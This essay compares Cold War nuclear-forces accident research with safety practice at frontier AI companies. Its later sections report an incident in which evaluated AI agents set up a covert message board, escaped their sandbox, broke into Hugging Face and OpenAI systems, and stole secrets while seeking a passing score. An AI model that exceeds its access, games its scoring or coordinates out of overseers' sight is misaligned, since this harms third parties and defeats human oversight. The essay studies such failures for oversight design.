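# What accident research on US nuclear forces teaches companies building advanced AI

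## Two theories of accidents and the record of US nuclear forces

An organizational accident has causes in an organization's structure, leadership and rewards, not only in a broken part or one person's mistake. Social scientists have looked for such causes in nuclear power plants, chemical works, shipping and space flight. One of their richest records comes from the US nuclear forces of the Cold War. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had crashes, fires, false alarms and breaches of its own launch rules. No nuclear weapon ever went off by accident, but *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) points out that the US incidents known from the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of the arsenal number in the thousands. The full extent of these incidents became public only later, under the Freedom of Information Act.

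Researchers have since asked whether companies that build advanced AI are prone to the same kinds of failure. The answer depends on what the nuclear research found and how firmly it established those findings, and scholars disagree about both. Some hold, with the sociologist Charles Perrow, that serious accidents will eventually happen in certain kinds of system, however hard people try to prevent them. Others hold that well-designed and well-run organizations can operate hazardous technology for long periods with almost no serious accidents. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan used the nuclear record to test the two views against each other.

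### Normal accident theory

Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry that condenses the theory, lists the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment as places where a failure can begin. Engineers know this and add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally, though, two or more failures, possibly small ones, combine in a way that no designer anticipated, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators.

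In Perrow's theory, whether a failure turns into a serious accident depends on two properties of the system. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect one another in ways the designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled because when one part gives way the others follow, but it is simple enough that anyone can understand what is happening. A university is complex because its people and departments affect one another in unplanned ways. It is also loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. The theory concerns systems that have both properties, such as nuclear plants and nuclear weapons.

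At Three Mile Island, four failures occurred together. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators, following their training, made matters worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

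Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, not because it happens often. He distinguishes it from the far more common accident caused by a failed component or a large, avoidable mistake, and he puts the most famous disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in that second group. Normal accident theory, read strictly, therefore covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. Many of the problems in the nuclear record came from pressure, rivalry and concealment, and complexity and coupling alone do not explain them.

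Perrow's theory also addresses who should hold authority in a dangerous system. In a tightly coupled system, authority should sit with the people at the top, because events move fast and only they can see the whole. A complex system needs authority at the bottom, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. A system with both properties needs both arrangements at once, which Perrow thought difficult and perhaps impossible. He advised abandoning the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, scaling them back sharply, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

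### High-reliability theory

Perrow's reasoning, and most of what other scholars had written about organizations, implied that certain hazardous operations should have been failing, but they were not. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, recounts how Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, set out in the mid-1980s to find out why. They studied air traffic control, the power operations of a Californian utility (later including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant) and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. On the carriers, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time over three years. They learned jobs in different parts of the ship and entered their notes into computers every few hours.

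High reliability theorists came to believe something more modest than their label suggests. They hold that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties", without supposing that human beings are perfectly rational. Sagan states this view fairly in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, which the blog essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes. He summarized the supporting research as four conditions.

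Leaders have to put safety first, and say so clearly and consistently enough that everyone below them knows it. The organization also needs redundancy, meaning backups and overlapping duties, so that it can be reliable even when its parts are not. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* gives examples from aircraft carriers, where a second crew member watched what the first was doing and crews had twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered phones.

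An organization also has to decentralize authority and support this with a strong shared culture and continuous training, so that people on the spot respond to surprises quickly and in the way their leaders would want. This is in effect the Berkeley answer to Perrow's dilemma about who should have authority. Roberts reports that decisions followed the hierarchy in routine operations, but moved in an emergency to whoever had the expertise, whatever their rank.

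The remaining condition in Sagan's summary is learning by trial and error, with simulations to fill the gaps. This fits the Berkeley work rather loosely. One of Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organization, which Roberts repeats, is that it is reluctant to learn its main tasks by trial and error at all, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". These organizations relied more on practice and on studying small failures closely.

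### How Sagan tested the theories

*The Limits of Safety* draws on formerly classified archives that, according to its publisher, Princeton University Press, reveal a hidden history of "close calls". Sagan examined the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule in Greenland, and the false warnings of Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980. He used the nuclear alert of October 1973 to check whether the military had learned from 1962. In each case, he asked which theory better explained what happened. Bourrier credits him with setting the two bodies of work against each other and calling one optimistic and the other pessimistic, although the Berkeley researchers had already argued with Perrow in their own papers.

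Sagan thought the US arsenal was a hard case for the pessimists because it had almost everything that high-reliability theorists ask for. National leaders had a very strong reason to prevent an accidental war, and would have suffered its consequences along with everyone else. SAC was well funded, and its members lived under military discipline, largely apart from civilian society, and under strong civilian control. Any serious safety problems could therefore not be blamed on poverty or indifference. The arsenal did look dangerous on Perrow's two dimensions. Sagan's later essay *More Will Be Worse* describes large arsenals as complex by necessity and tightly coupled by design, because a force that must retaliate promptly under attack cannot have slack.

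Sagan also expanded the theory he was testing. Perrow's argument is mainly about the structure of systems. Sagan added that a large organization contains groups with different interests, and that its members can process only so much information. Perrow accepted the addition and wrote that he had given both points too little emphasis. Sagan could use this expanded theory to reply to each of the four conditions.

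He argued that safety is always just one of several goals. Some people at the top may rank it highest, while others care more about output, the size of their own unit or their next promotion. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own. This seriously violated the missile's safety rules, but it improved the officers' readiness to fight.

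Redundancy can do harm. SAC's bomber patrol over Thule was meant as an extra check on warnings of attack, but if a bomber had crashed, it could itself have caused a false warning. Each backup makes a system more complicated and harder to understand, and may conceal a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Sagan also noticed that organizations add backups for reasons unrelated to reliability. Leaders need to be seen acting after an accident, and a new layer of protection gives someone more staff and independence.

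Sagan accepted Perrow's dilemma about authority and doubted that socialization could resolve it. Crews cannot train for emergencies that nobody has imagined or that are too politically awkward to rehearse. Intense loyalty also leads members to worry about the organization's reputation, look down on outsiders and dissenters, and sometimes cover things up. The military model of discipline and isolation conflicts with democratic values, which limits how far other organizations could copy it. The discipline was also weaker than it seemed. Borrie notes that Sagan documented alcoholism, drug abuse and mental illness among people who worked with the weapons.

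The evidence is strongest on how well organizations learn from accidents. An investigation that finds an operator at fault clears the leaders, and firing an operator usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they have good reason not to report mistakes. Investigators looked into the Malmstrom officers after the crisis, but the evidence had been altered in ways that kept higher authorities from learning what the officers had done.

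Two similar incidents happened during the same weeks. Early in the crisis SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific as scheduled for a test. No one in the responsible organizations had thought through how Soviet intelligence might interpret the launch. On October 28 the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) was told that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape, and the control room discovered this only after the expected explosion did not occur. Sagan found that commanders changed none of the relevant procedures after these incidents, and that in October 1973 they repeated accident-prone operations from 1962.

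Sagan's verdict was milder than these incidents might suggest. In the book's closing passage, which the blogger Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that political authorities had asked the military to do the impossible by demanding weapons that were ready at any moment, even after a devastating attack, but never went off by accident or without permission. He judged that the commands had performed "with less success than we knew" but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributed their failures to limits that any organization would meet, not to incompetence. He therefore argued that the burden of proof lies with those who expect safe management to continue indefinitely, and that they cannot meet it by pointing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed", a phrase Borrie quotes.

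### The objection from the absence of catastrophe

The obvious objection to Sagan is that in more than sixty years there had been no accidental nuclear detonation. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) first raise this objection against Perrow in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow rated nuclear weapons, aircraft and military early warning among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, so these should have the worst accident rates. But airliners also rarely crash, whereas mining, which he rated fairly low, has always been very dangerous. Leveson and colleagues add that a reader can take Sagan's near misses, events that could have led to a disaster but did not, as evidence of either luck or strong defenses.

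The US military took the second view. After the Cuban crisis, a Defense Department assessment praised the forces for "an exemplary degree of professional competence and skill". *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) quotes this praise alongside an incident from Sagan's book. In August 1962, the crew of a B-52 bomber carrying thermonuclear weapons on airborne alert made a navigational error over Alaska. They flew about 1,300 miles without noticing it, on a course that would eventually have taken them into Soviet airspace. Ground controllers in Alaska spotted the error when the bomber was within 300 miles of that airspace and radioed a change of course. An optimist can say that the system caught the crew's mistake, while a pessimist can reply that by then the bomber was probably within range of Soviet fighters. Toton and Scouras add that nobody has assessed how likely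 such close calls were to escalate, so counting them does not give a probability of war.

Perrow's general reply to the objection is that it is very hard to have a catastrophe. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because the other conditions, such as the wind or a crowded neighborhood with no warning, were absent. A very dangerous system can therefore go a long time without a disaster. This is a good argument against complacency, but if both disasters and their absence fit the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. Perrow conceded, in a note that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have judged some systems loosely coupled because they had few accidents.

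Sagan gives a narrower reply in *More Will Be Worse*, where he compares the superpowers' experience to walking across thin ice. Two states did it once, but that is no reason to think that they can keep doing it or that others can do it too. Borrie cites a Chatham House study that collected cases in which equipment or procedures failed or gave ambiguous signals, and only one person's judgment, which went against them, prevented nuclear use.

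The Berkeley group could instead argue that trouble at SAC does not refute anything it found on aircraft carriers. According to Bourrier, the group chose a handful of organizations that it already had reason to think reliable, and never meant to certify hazardous organizations in general. It did not count NASA among the reliable ones, for instance. Rochlin came to regret the label "high reliability" and would have preferred "reliability-seeking". Roberts acknowledges, though, that most research in the tradition picks organizations because they seem reliable and then looks at what they have in common. Without a comparison group of less reliable organizations, nobody can tell whether the common features produce the safety. Leveson and colleagues also point out that the researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when there was slack to delay or divert aircraft, and that air traffic control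 is safe largely because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled.

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* devoted a special issue to the debate in 1994. Bourrier describes the stream of articles that followed, some supporting one theory, some supporting the other and some trying to reconcile them. Researchers did not agree on which theory was right. Even so, high-reliability theorists in particular should not be reassured by a clean record. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018), summarizes their finding that reliable organizations treat the absence of failure as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.

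One can learn more from near misses by asking what ended each of them. Ground controllers caught the lost bomber, so that safeguard worked, though late. The test tape was caught only when it became clear that Tampa had not been hit, and nothing inside SAC caught the Vandenberg launch. These incidents support Sagan's claims that the safeguards worked less well than the people in charge believed, and that those people learned little from finding out. They do not establish the stronger claim that a nuclear accident was inevitable.

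Leveson and colleagues argue that both camps treat whole industries as if each had a fixed amount of complexity and coupling, when engineers choose how much of either to put into a particular design. Designers can also remove a hazard, which is often cheaper and more effective than adding backups. *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, adds that both theories consider a system only once it is in the field. Its example is a Patriot missile battery that failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991. The cause was a timing error that specialists already knew about. They had written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without a restart. The accident happened because the people who wrote the software were too far removed from the people who used it. Complexity did not make it inevitable,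 and a better culture in the battery would not have prevented it.

### From nuclear forces to AI companies

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its staff train a model on very large amounts of text and other data, then train it further to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests. They also run evaluations, which test what the model can do or how it behaves. They may then release the model to the public. They also use it themselves for work such as writing code and running experiments, and this internal deployment can begin well before a release or happen without one. Models increasingly work as agents, using software tools to pursue a task over many steps. One hazard particular to this work is misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users intend.

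Dietterich was among the first to bring accident research to AI. He argued in 2018 that in high-risk uses the AI system and the people around it must together function as a high-reliability organization, and that AI should not be deployed where those people cannot achieve this. For example, a police force might check every false alarm from a face recognition system at a public event, but an officer in a gunfight could not do so with the same software in a body camera. In the same year the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew on the pessimistic side of the debate and asked how governments should regulate for "normal" AI accidents. Dietterich was concerned with organizations that use AI, but in 2023 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside wrote about those that develop it, and named organizational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk from AI.

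The dispute between the two theories shows how much depends on particular conditions, so AI companies and nuclear forces have to be compared condition by condition rather than by overall resemblance. A finding about nuclear forces applies to AI companies if the condition that produced it is also present in those companies and nothing there offsets it.

Tight coupling illustrates the test. SAC's commanders had to be able to act at once because a Soviet missile could arrive about thirty minutes after launch. No AI company faces that deadline, so anyone applying the finding to AI companies must identify another source of haste, such as agents that take hundreds of actions before a person reviews the first. Even then, the danger may be smaller because a company can often shut an agent down or go back to an earlier model, while no commander could call back a ballistic missile in flight. Whether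 that option helps depends on the organization, because staff must notice the problem in time and managers must let them act.

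## Warning signs that do not stop the work

People inside an organization often notice a problem well before it does any damage, but the work goes on anyway. Typically, staff see a weak signal, such as a reading slightly outside the expected range or a program doing something nobody asked for, and fit it into a familiar category like a glitch, a known bug or ordinary noise. Each category has a customary response, usually to make a note or a repair and carry on. If no harm follows, continuing looks like the right decision, and the next person who sees a similar signal has a precedent for not stopping.

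The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual drift in which an organization repeats a practice that breaks its safety norms, suffers no disaster, and comes to regard the practice as normal. Shuttle engineers had for years seen and openly documented erosion of the O-ring seals in the booster rockets, and every flight that returned safely made the erosion look more acceptable. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued for a delay. Managers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but by then anyone who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. The managers were competent and sincerely believed in their decision, and did not knowingly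 trade safety for the schedule.

A run of successes is much weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose that one run in fifty ends in disaster. An organization would still have about a two-in-three chance of completing twenty runs without one (0.98^20 is about 0.67), so twenty clean runs barely distinguish a 2 percent risk from no risk. A clean record also covers only the conditions the organization has already worked in. The Thiokol engineers were worried because the forecast was below freezing. At an AI company, conditions change every time staff train a more capable model. A near miss is also bad news as well as good, because even when an eroded seal holds, something is damaging it.

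### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD's computers, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined satellite and radar data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command center, a backup center in Maryland, and SAC. On November 9, 1979, the screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Operators had seen false warnings before, but Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that this one had the signature of an all-out attack. It looked that way because data from a software test simulating such an attack had entered the live warning system. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard.

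According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was meant to use an off-line backup system. NORAD officials had already recognized that testing on the warning computers was a problem and had asked for a separate machine, but their request failed for "lack of funds", as they admitted in a briefing to Senator Gary Hart that December. The briefing is among the declassified documents in *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The same type of error had occurred in 1962, when test data on a live system produced a false report of a missile about to hit Tampa.

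Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had been criticizing NORAD's computers since 1978, but for other reasons. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. It also reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force made NORAD use standard military computers that were inadequate for the job. GAO blamed these arrangements for years of delay, but attributed the false alarms to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks. The most specific warning about the November 1979 false alarm was therefore NORAD's own request for a test computer.

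After the false alarm, NORAD built a test facility away from the mountain at a cost of $16 million. Officials completed the approvals in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, but said in the same letter that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the alarm. The test facility did not begin operating until September 29, and by then NORAD had sent out more false warnings.

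The new warnings had a different cause. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 a 46-cent chip in the communications equipment began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff had no display of what their system was sending, so their own screens could be clear while SAC's showed missiles.

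The first sign came on May 28, when false missile counts appeared at two command posts for a few seconds. Nobody convened a conference to assess them. Such errors were familiar. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment produced a random false message two or three times a year. NORAD had not kept records of these faults.

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's display showed missiles as well. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical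 pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The duty officer at the Pentagon still called a higher-level conference, intending to end the incident. The conference triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

NORAD then ran its system in the June 3 configuration to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault returned on June 6. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that day, describes the data as "almost identical" to those of June 3. SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon had set up a continuous telephone conference after the first alarm, but SAC's crews started their engines again because the duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of an attack.

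This last episode is the clearest failure to learn. The chip was hard to find in three days, but changing the duty officer's instructions required only a decision. After June 6, SAC told him to first compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors under most conditions. NORAD also gave its line checks a different format, added software to trace each message, and installed a display of outgoing warnings, all of which it could have done without knowing which chip had failed.

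### How much NORAD learned

According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that defense officials were reluctant to admit organizational failings and preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person who had loaded the wrong tape. The repair work partly supports him. In an appendix, Hart and Goldwater list eight completed engineering studies. Four examined whether tarnish on the chip's pins had caused the malfunction, and all four concluded that it had not.

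There is also evidence against him. In June, unlike in November, NORAD launched no fighters, and the president's airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that some unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert, and in a memo that the National Security Archive later released, he called the situation "very serious". His remedy was to rely on the people in the system, who had recognized the false data each time.

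Hart and Goldwater agreed with Brown. They judged that "the total system worked properly", because people had caught the machines' errors, and they denied that the country had been close to nuclear war. Sagan objects that the circumstances were favorable. If the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, commanders might have been more inclined to believe them. Such a coincidence was plausible, since on March 15, 1980, between the two sets of false alarms, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them appeared at first to threaten the United States.

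The officials also gave inconsistent accounts of how well people had handled the November warning. NORAD's briefers told Hart they had thought almost from the start that it was very probably false. According to the Archive's later release, however, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. If that is right, the human check Brown relied on was less dependable than senators had been told.

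NORAD learned mostly from one failure at a time. After test data caused a false alarm, it stopped testing software on live computers, and after a line check caused another, it stopped using attack messages to check lines. In 1981 GAO expected neither failure to recur. But four years later, it told a congressional committee that the warning system's general condition was still somewhat similar to what it had reported in 1981.

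### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 with enough dates and times to reconstruct what its staff saw and decided.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards for the evaluation to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but all of them could fetch software packages from the same internal service.

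The first signs came from training runs in May. On May 12 an agent could not complete its task without a file it had no access to, so it left a note in the shared service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unsanctioned message board. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the board, as well as instances of disallowed internet access, but work with the agents continued.

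On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A test of hacking ability naturally produces activity that looks like hacking, so the alert may have seemed less serious than it would have elsewhere. The responders apparently did not discover that agents had gained administrator access to the service a day earlier.

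Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable. The next day responders found the compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service without the weaknesses they had found, and on July 6 they reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

The restart is the most questionable decision in the sequence. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet responders had identified the board on June 27, and another team had seen it in use a month earlier. A leader who knew only about the July 5 compromise could see it as a software flaw that staff had since fixed. Knowing about the board would have given that leader reason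 to ask what the agents were doing together and whether they would do it again.

The agents were back on the internet on July 8 and had built a new message board in the rebuilt service. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined this period in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's decisions before and after the attack,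 so the account of those decisions is the company's own.

Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI was still treating the break-in as someone else's attack when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

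On July 19 another alert went off, this time because agents in a further ExploitGym run were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began to stop the runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found evidence of its link to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and announced it on July 21.

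The July 19, 2026 alert went off six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face was over. The intrusion had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, without anyone at OpenAI intervening. Unlike the people who recognized the false attack in June 1980 while it was still on their screens, nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion while it was happening.

The incident closely fits the first steps of the mechanism. Staff noticed signals in May, June and early July, and treated each as something they knew how to handle. OpenAI writes that such behavior does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". There is less evidence of the final step, in which a lack of harm becomes a reason to continue. OpenAI's account does not show anyone arguing that the message board must be safe because it had done no damage so far. The sequence also lasted only about two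 months, whereas the shuttle program kept flying for years despite eroded seals. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that staff misclassified a new kind of problem than that they gradually lowered their standards.

### Who had the authority to stop

SAC had decided in advance what to do in case of doubt. The duty controller could send the bomber crews to their aircraft on his own authority, without waiting for a conference or for proof, because missiles from submarines could arrive within minutes and destroy the bombers on the ground. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice as prudent, because starting the engines committed no one to an attack and senior leaders controlled every later step. Deciding that there was no threat was up to someone more senior, the commander of NORAD.

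On June 27 OpenAI's on-call staff could also have acted quickly, but they had no comparable rule. They gave advice, and the agents kept running. The company has since promised to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, which suggests that those rights had been unclear. When a signal was ambiguous, each organization's default response served its main mission. SAC made its bombers readier to fly, and OpenAI let the evaluation finish.

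Stopping would have been easier for OpenAI than for NORAD. NORAD could not switch off its warning system while it looked for a fault, because the country would have had no warning of a real attack. It could only choose between the main computers and a backup, and it switched to the backup after the second June alarm. Pausing an evaluation wastes computing time and delays a result, but staff can run it again later.

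The authority to stop a run is also different from the authority to remove the cause of the trouble. NORAD's commander was responsible for warning the country of an attack, but he could not buy a test computer without money from others. GAO reports that on three occasions a NORAD commander asked the Air Force to place the managers of the computer program near the mountain, without success. Hart and Goldwater found the management of the warning system split among four commands. They saw no evidence that this had contributed to the June alarms, but they were disturbed that the system was run this way. At OpenAI, the responders of July 5 had enough authority to take a service offline and repair it, but the leaders responsible for incidents lacked the information to decide well on the larger question of whether the evaluations should resume.

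OpenAI's new rules cover both pausing and restarting work. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and whoever is paged may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. When it published its report, the company was also working on a way to shut down evaluations automatically if nobody answered.

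Other parts of the plan were further from completion in August. OpenAI was still developing a severity scale to determine which behavior staff must escalate. Behavior requiring escalation was to include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen by late June. A planned protocol would name the teams that must take part in a response and specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders who might be affected, and approve a restart.

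The 30-minute rule is the most important change because it shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop, who would have borne it on June 27, to those who want to continue. Similarly, shuttle managers once had to make a case for launching. The rule still relies on people to follow it, probably at inconvenient times and with colleagues waiting for results. It also depends on what counts as a false alert. The responders on June 27 had correctly identified the source of the activity, and a similar team might again decide that an alert with a known source is false.

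### Drift or learning

Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions for normalization of deviance exist throughout the AI industry. They identify four such conditions from the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The first is pressure to produce, which turns safety work into an obstacle. The second is false assurance from past success. The third is that organizations divide work in ways that keep safety information from the people who could act on it, and the fourth is that outside oversight gradually loses its independence.

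They find all four at frontier AI companies. The companies compete to release models. When a model passes its evaluations and causes no visible harm, they treat this as evidence that both the model and the evaluations are sound. Safety researchers have resigned, saying that their employers put products ahead of safety. The companies also write, apply and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as a sign that the concern is no longer hypothetical.

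Barkett and colleagues' evidence is mostly indirect. They concede that the resignations, the revised safety policies and the gap between test results and real-world behavior are consistent with normalization, but "also consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". An outsider may not be able to tell whether a company that relaxes a safety rule has become complacent or has discovered that the rule was badly designed. They also acknowledge that AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They think that awareness is not enough when the organization's structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

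They propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or letting their standards drift. Researchers would collect each version of a company's safety policies and other published safety documents, code whether each revision made the rules stricter or looser, and compare the revision dates with the dates of new safety information and competitors' moves. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous should become better specified or stronger. If standards are drifting, revisions should follow competitors' moves, and the language should become more permissive. The researchers could then add former employees' public testimony to the timeline to see whether independent accounts describe the same erosion.

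This would be an improvement on arguing from individual episodes, because it specifies in advance what would count against the theory. It would not settle every case, since a competitor's new model can bring both new safety information and commercial pressure, and a policy revision that follows could be a response to either. Published policies may also not reflect the kind of decision that mattered most in July, because no one had to revise a policy for the evaluations to resume.

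OpenAI's changes since the incident fit the learning explanation, at least on paper. The changes followed new safety information and made the rules stricter. But NORAD also tightened its rules after a public failure. A harder test is whether OpenAI still pauses on uncertain alerts after a year in which most such alerts have proved harmless.

### Judging decisions after the outcome is known

Everyone who studies these cases knows how they ended, which invites hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. This bias makes the relevant signals stand out and makes similar signals that led to nothing easy to overlook. Research on normalization of deviance is especially prone to it because, as Barkett and colleagues note, people assemble the full record of small decisions only after a disaster. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented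 them thoroughly, and they say such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

From January 1979 through June 1980, NORAD staff held 3,703 routine conferences about events such as changes to the sensors or natural heat sources that resembled a missile launch. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater count only four threat assessment conferences, the next level up, in that period. An officer who dismissed an odd reading would nearly always have been right. At the time, the brief display of May 28 was one more fault of a kind that came up a few times a year, although it looks like a warning now.

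OpenAI uses a mild form of this defense when it writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the same facts more harshly, saying the company "missed and failed to act on" the warnings. Choosing between these descriptions requires looking at what staff knew on each date and leaving out what came later.

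By that standard, the case against the team that saw the message board in May is fairly weak. Agents do many strange things in training, and a few notes about a missing file do not obviously point to an attack on another company. The June 27 decision is harder to defend. The responders knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and moving through the network, which already breached the test's boundaries. By July 5 the staff also knew that agents had taken over an internal service. They had enough reason to keep the evaluations off until someone had explained the agents' behavior, even if they could not foresee the attack on Hugging Face. NORAD's request for a separate test computer also meets the standard, since officials made it before the alarm that proved them right.

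The damage done by a delay matters as much as the chance of harm. If a pause would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity is greater than the damage done by the delay. Suppose an incident would do a thousand times as much damage as an hour's delay. An hour's pause is then worthwhile if the chance of an incident is above 0.1 percent. Staff who are 99.8 percent sure that an alert is harmless should therefore pause, even though nearly all such pauses will prove unnecessary.

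A precaution can also do harm. When SAC's crews started their engines, Soviet officers might have detected the activity and raised their own alert. Reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether this could set off a chain reaction, and an official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. An AI company that pauses an evaluation does not provoke anyone in this way, and the main hidden harm is the effect on its staff. People who are repeatedly paged for false alarms will start to expect the next page to be false too, and may learn to clear alerts quickly without investigating them.

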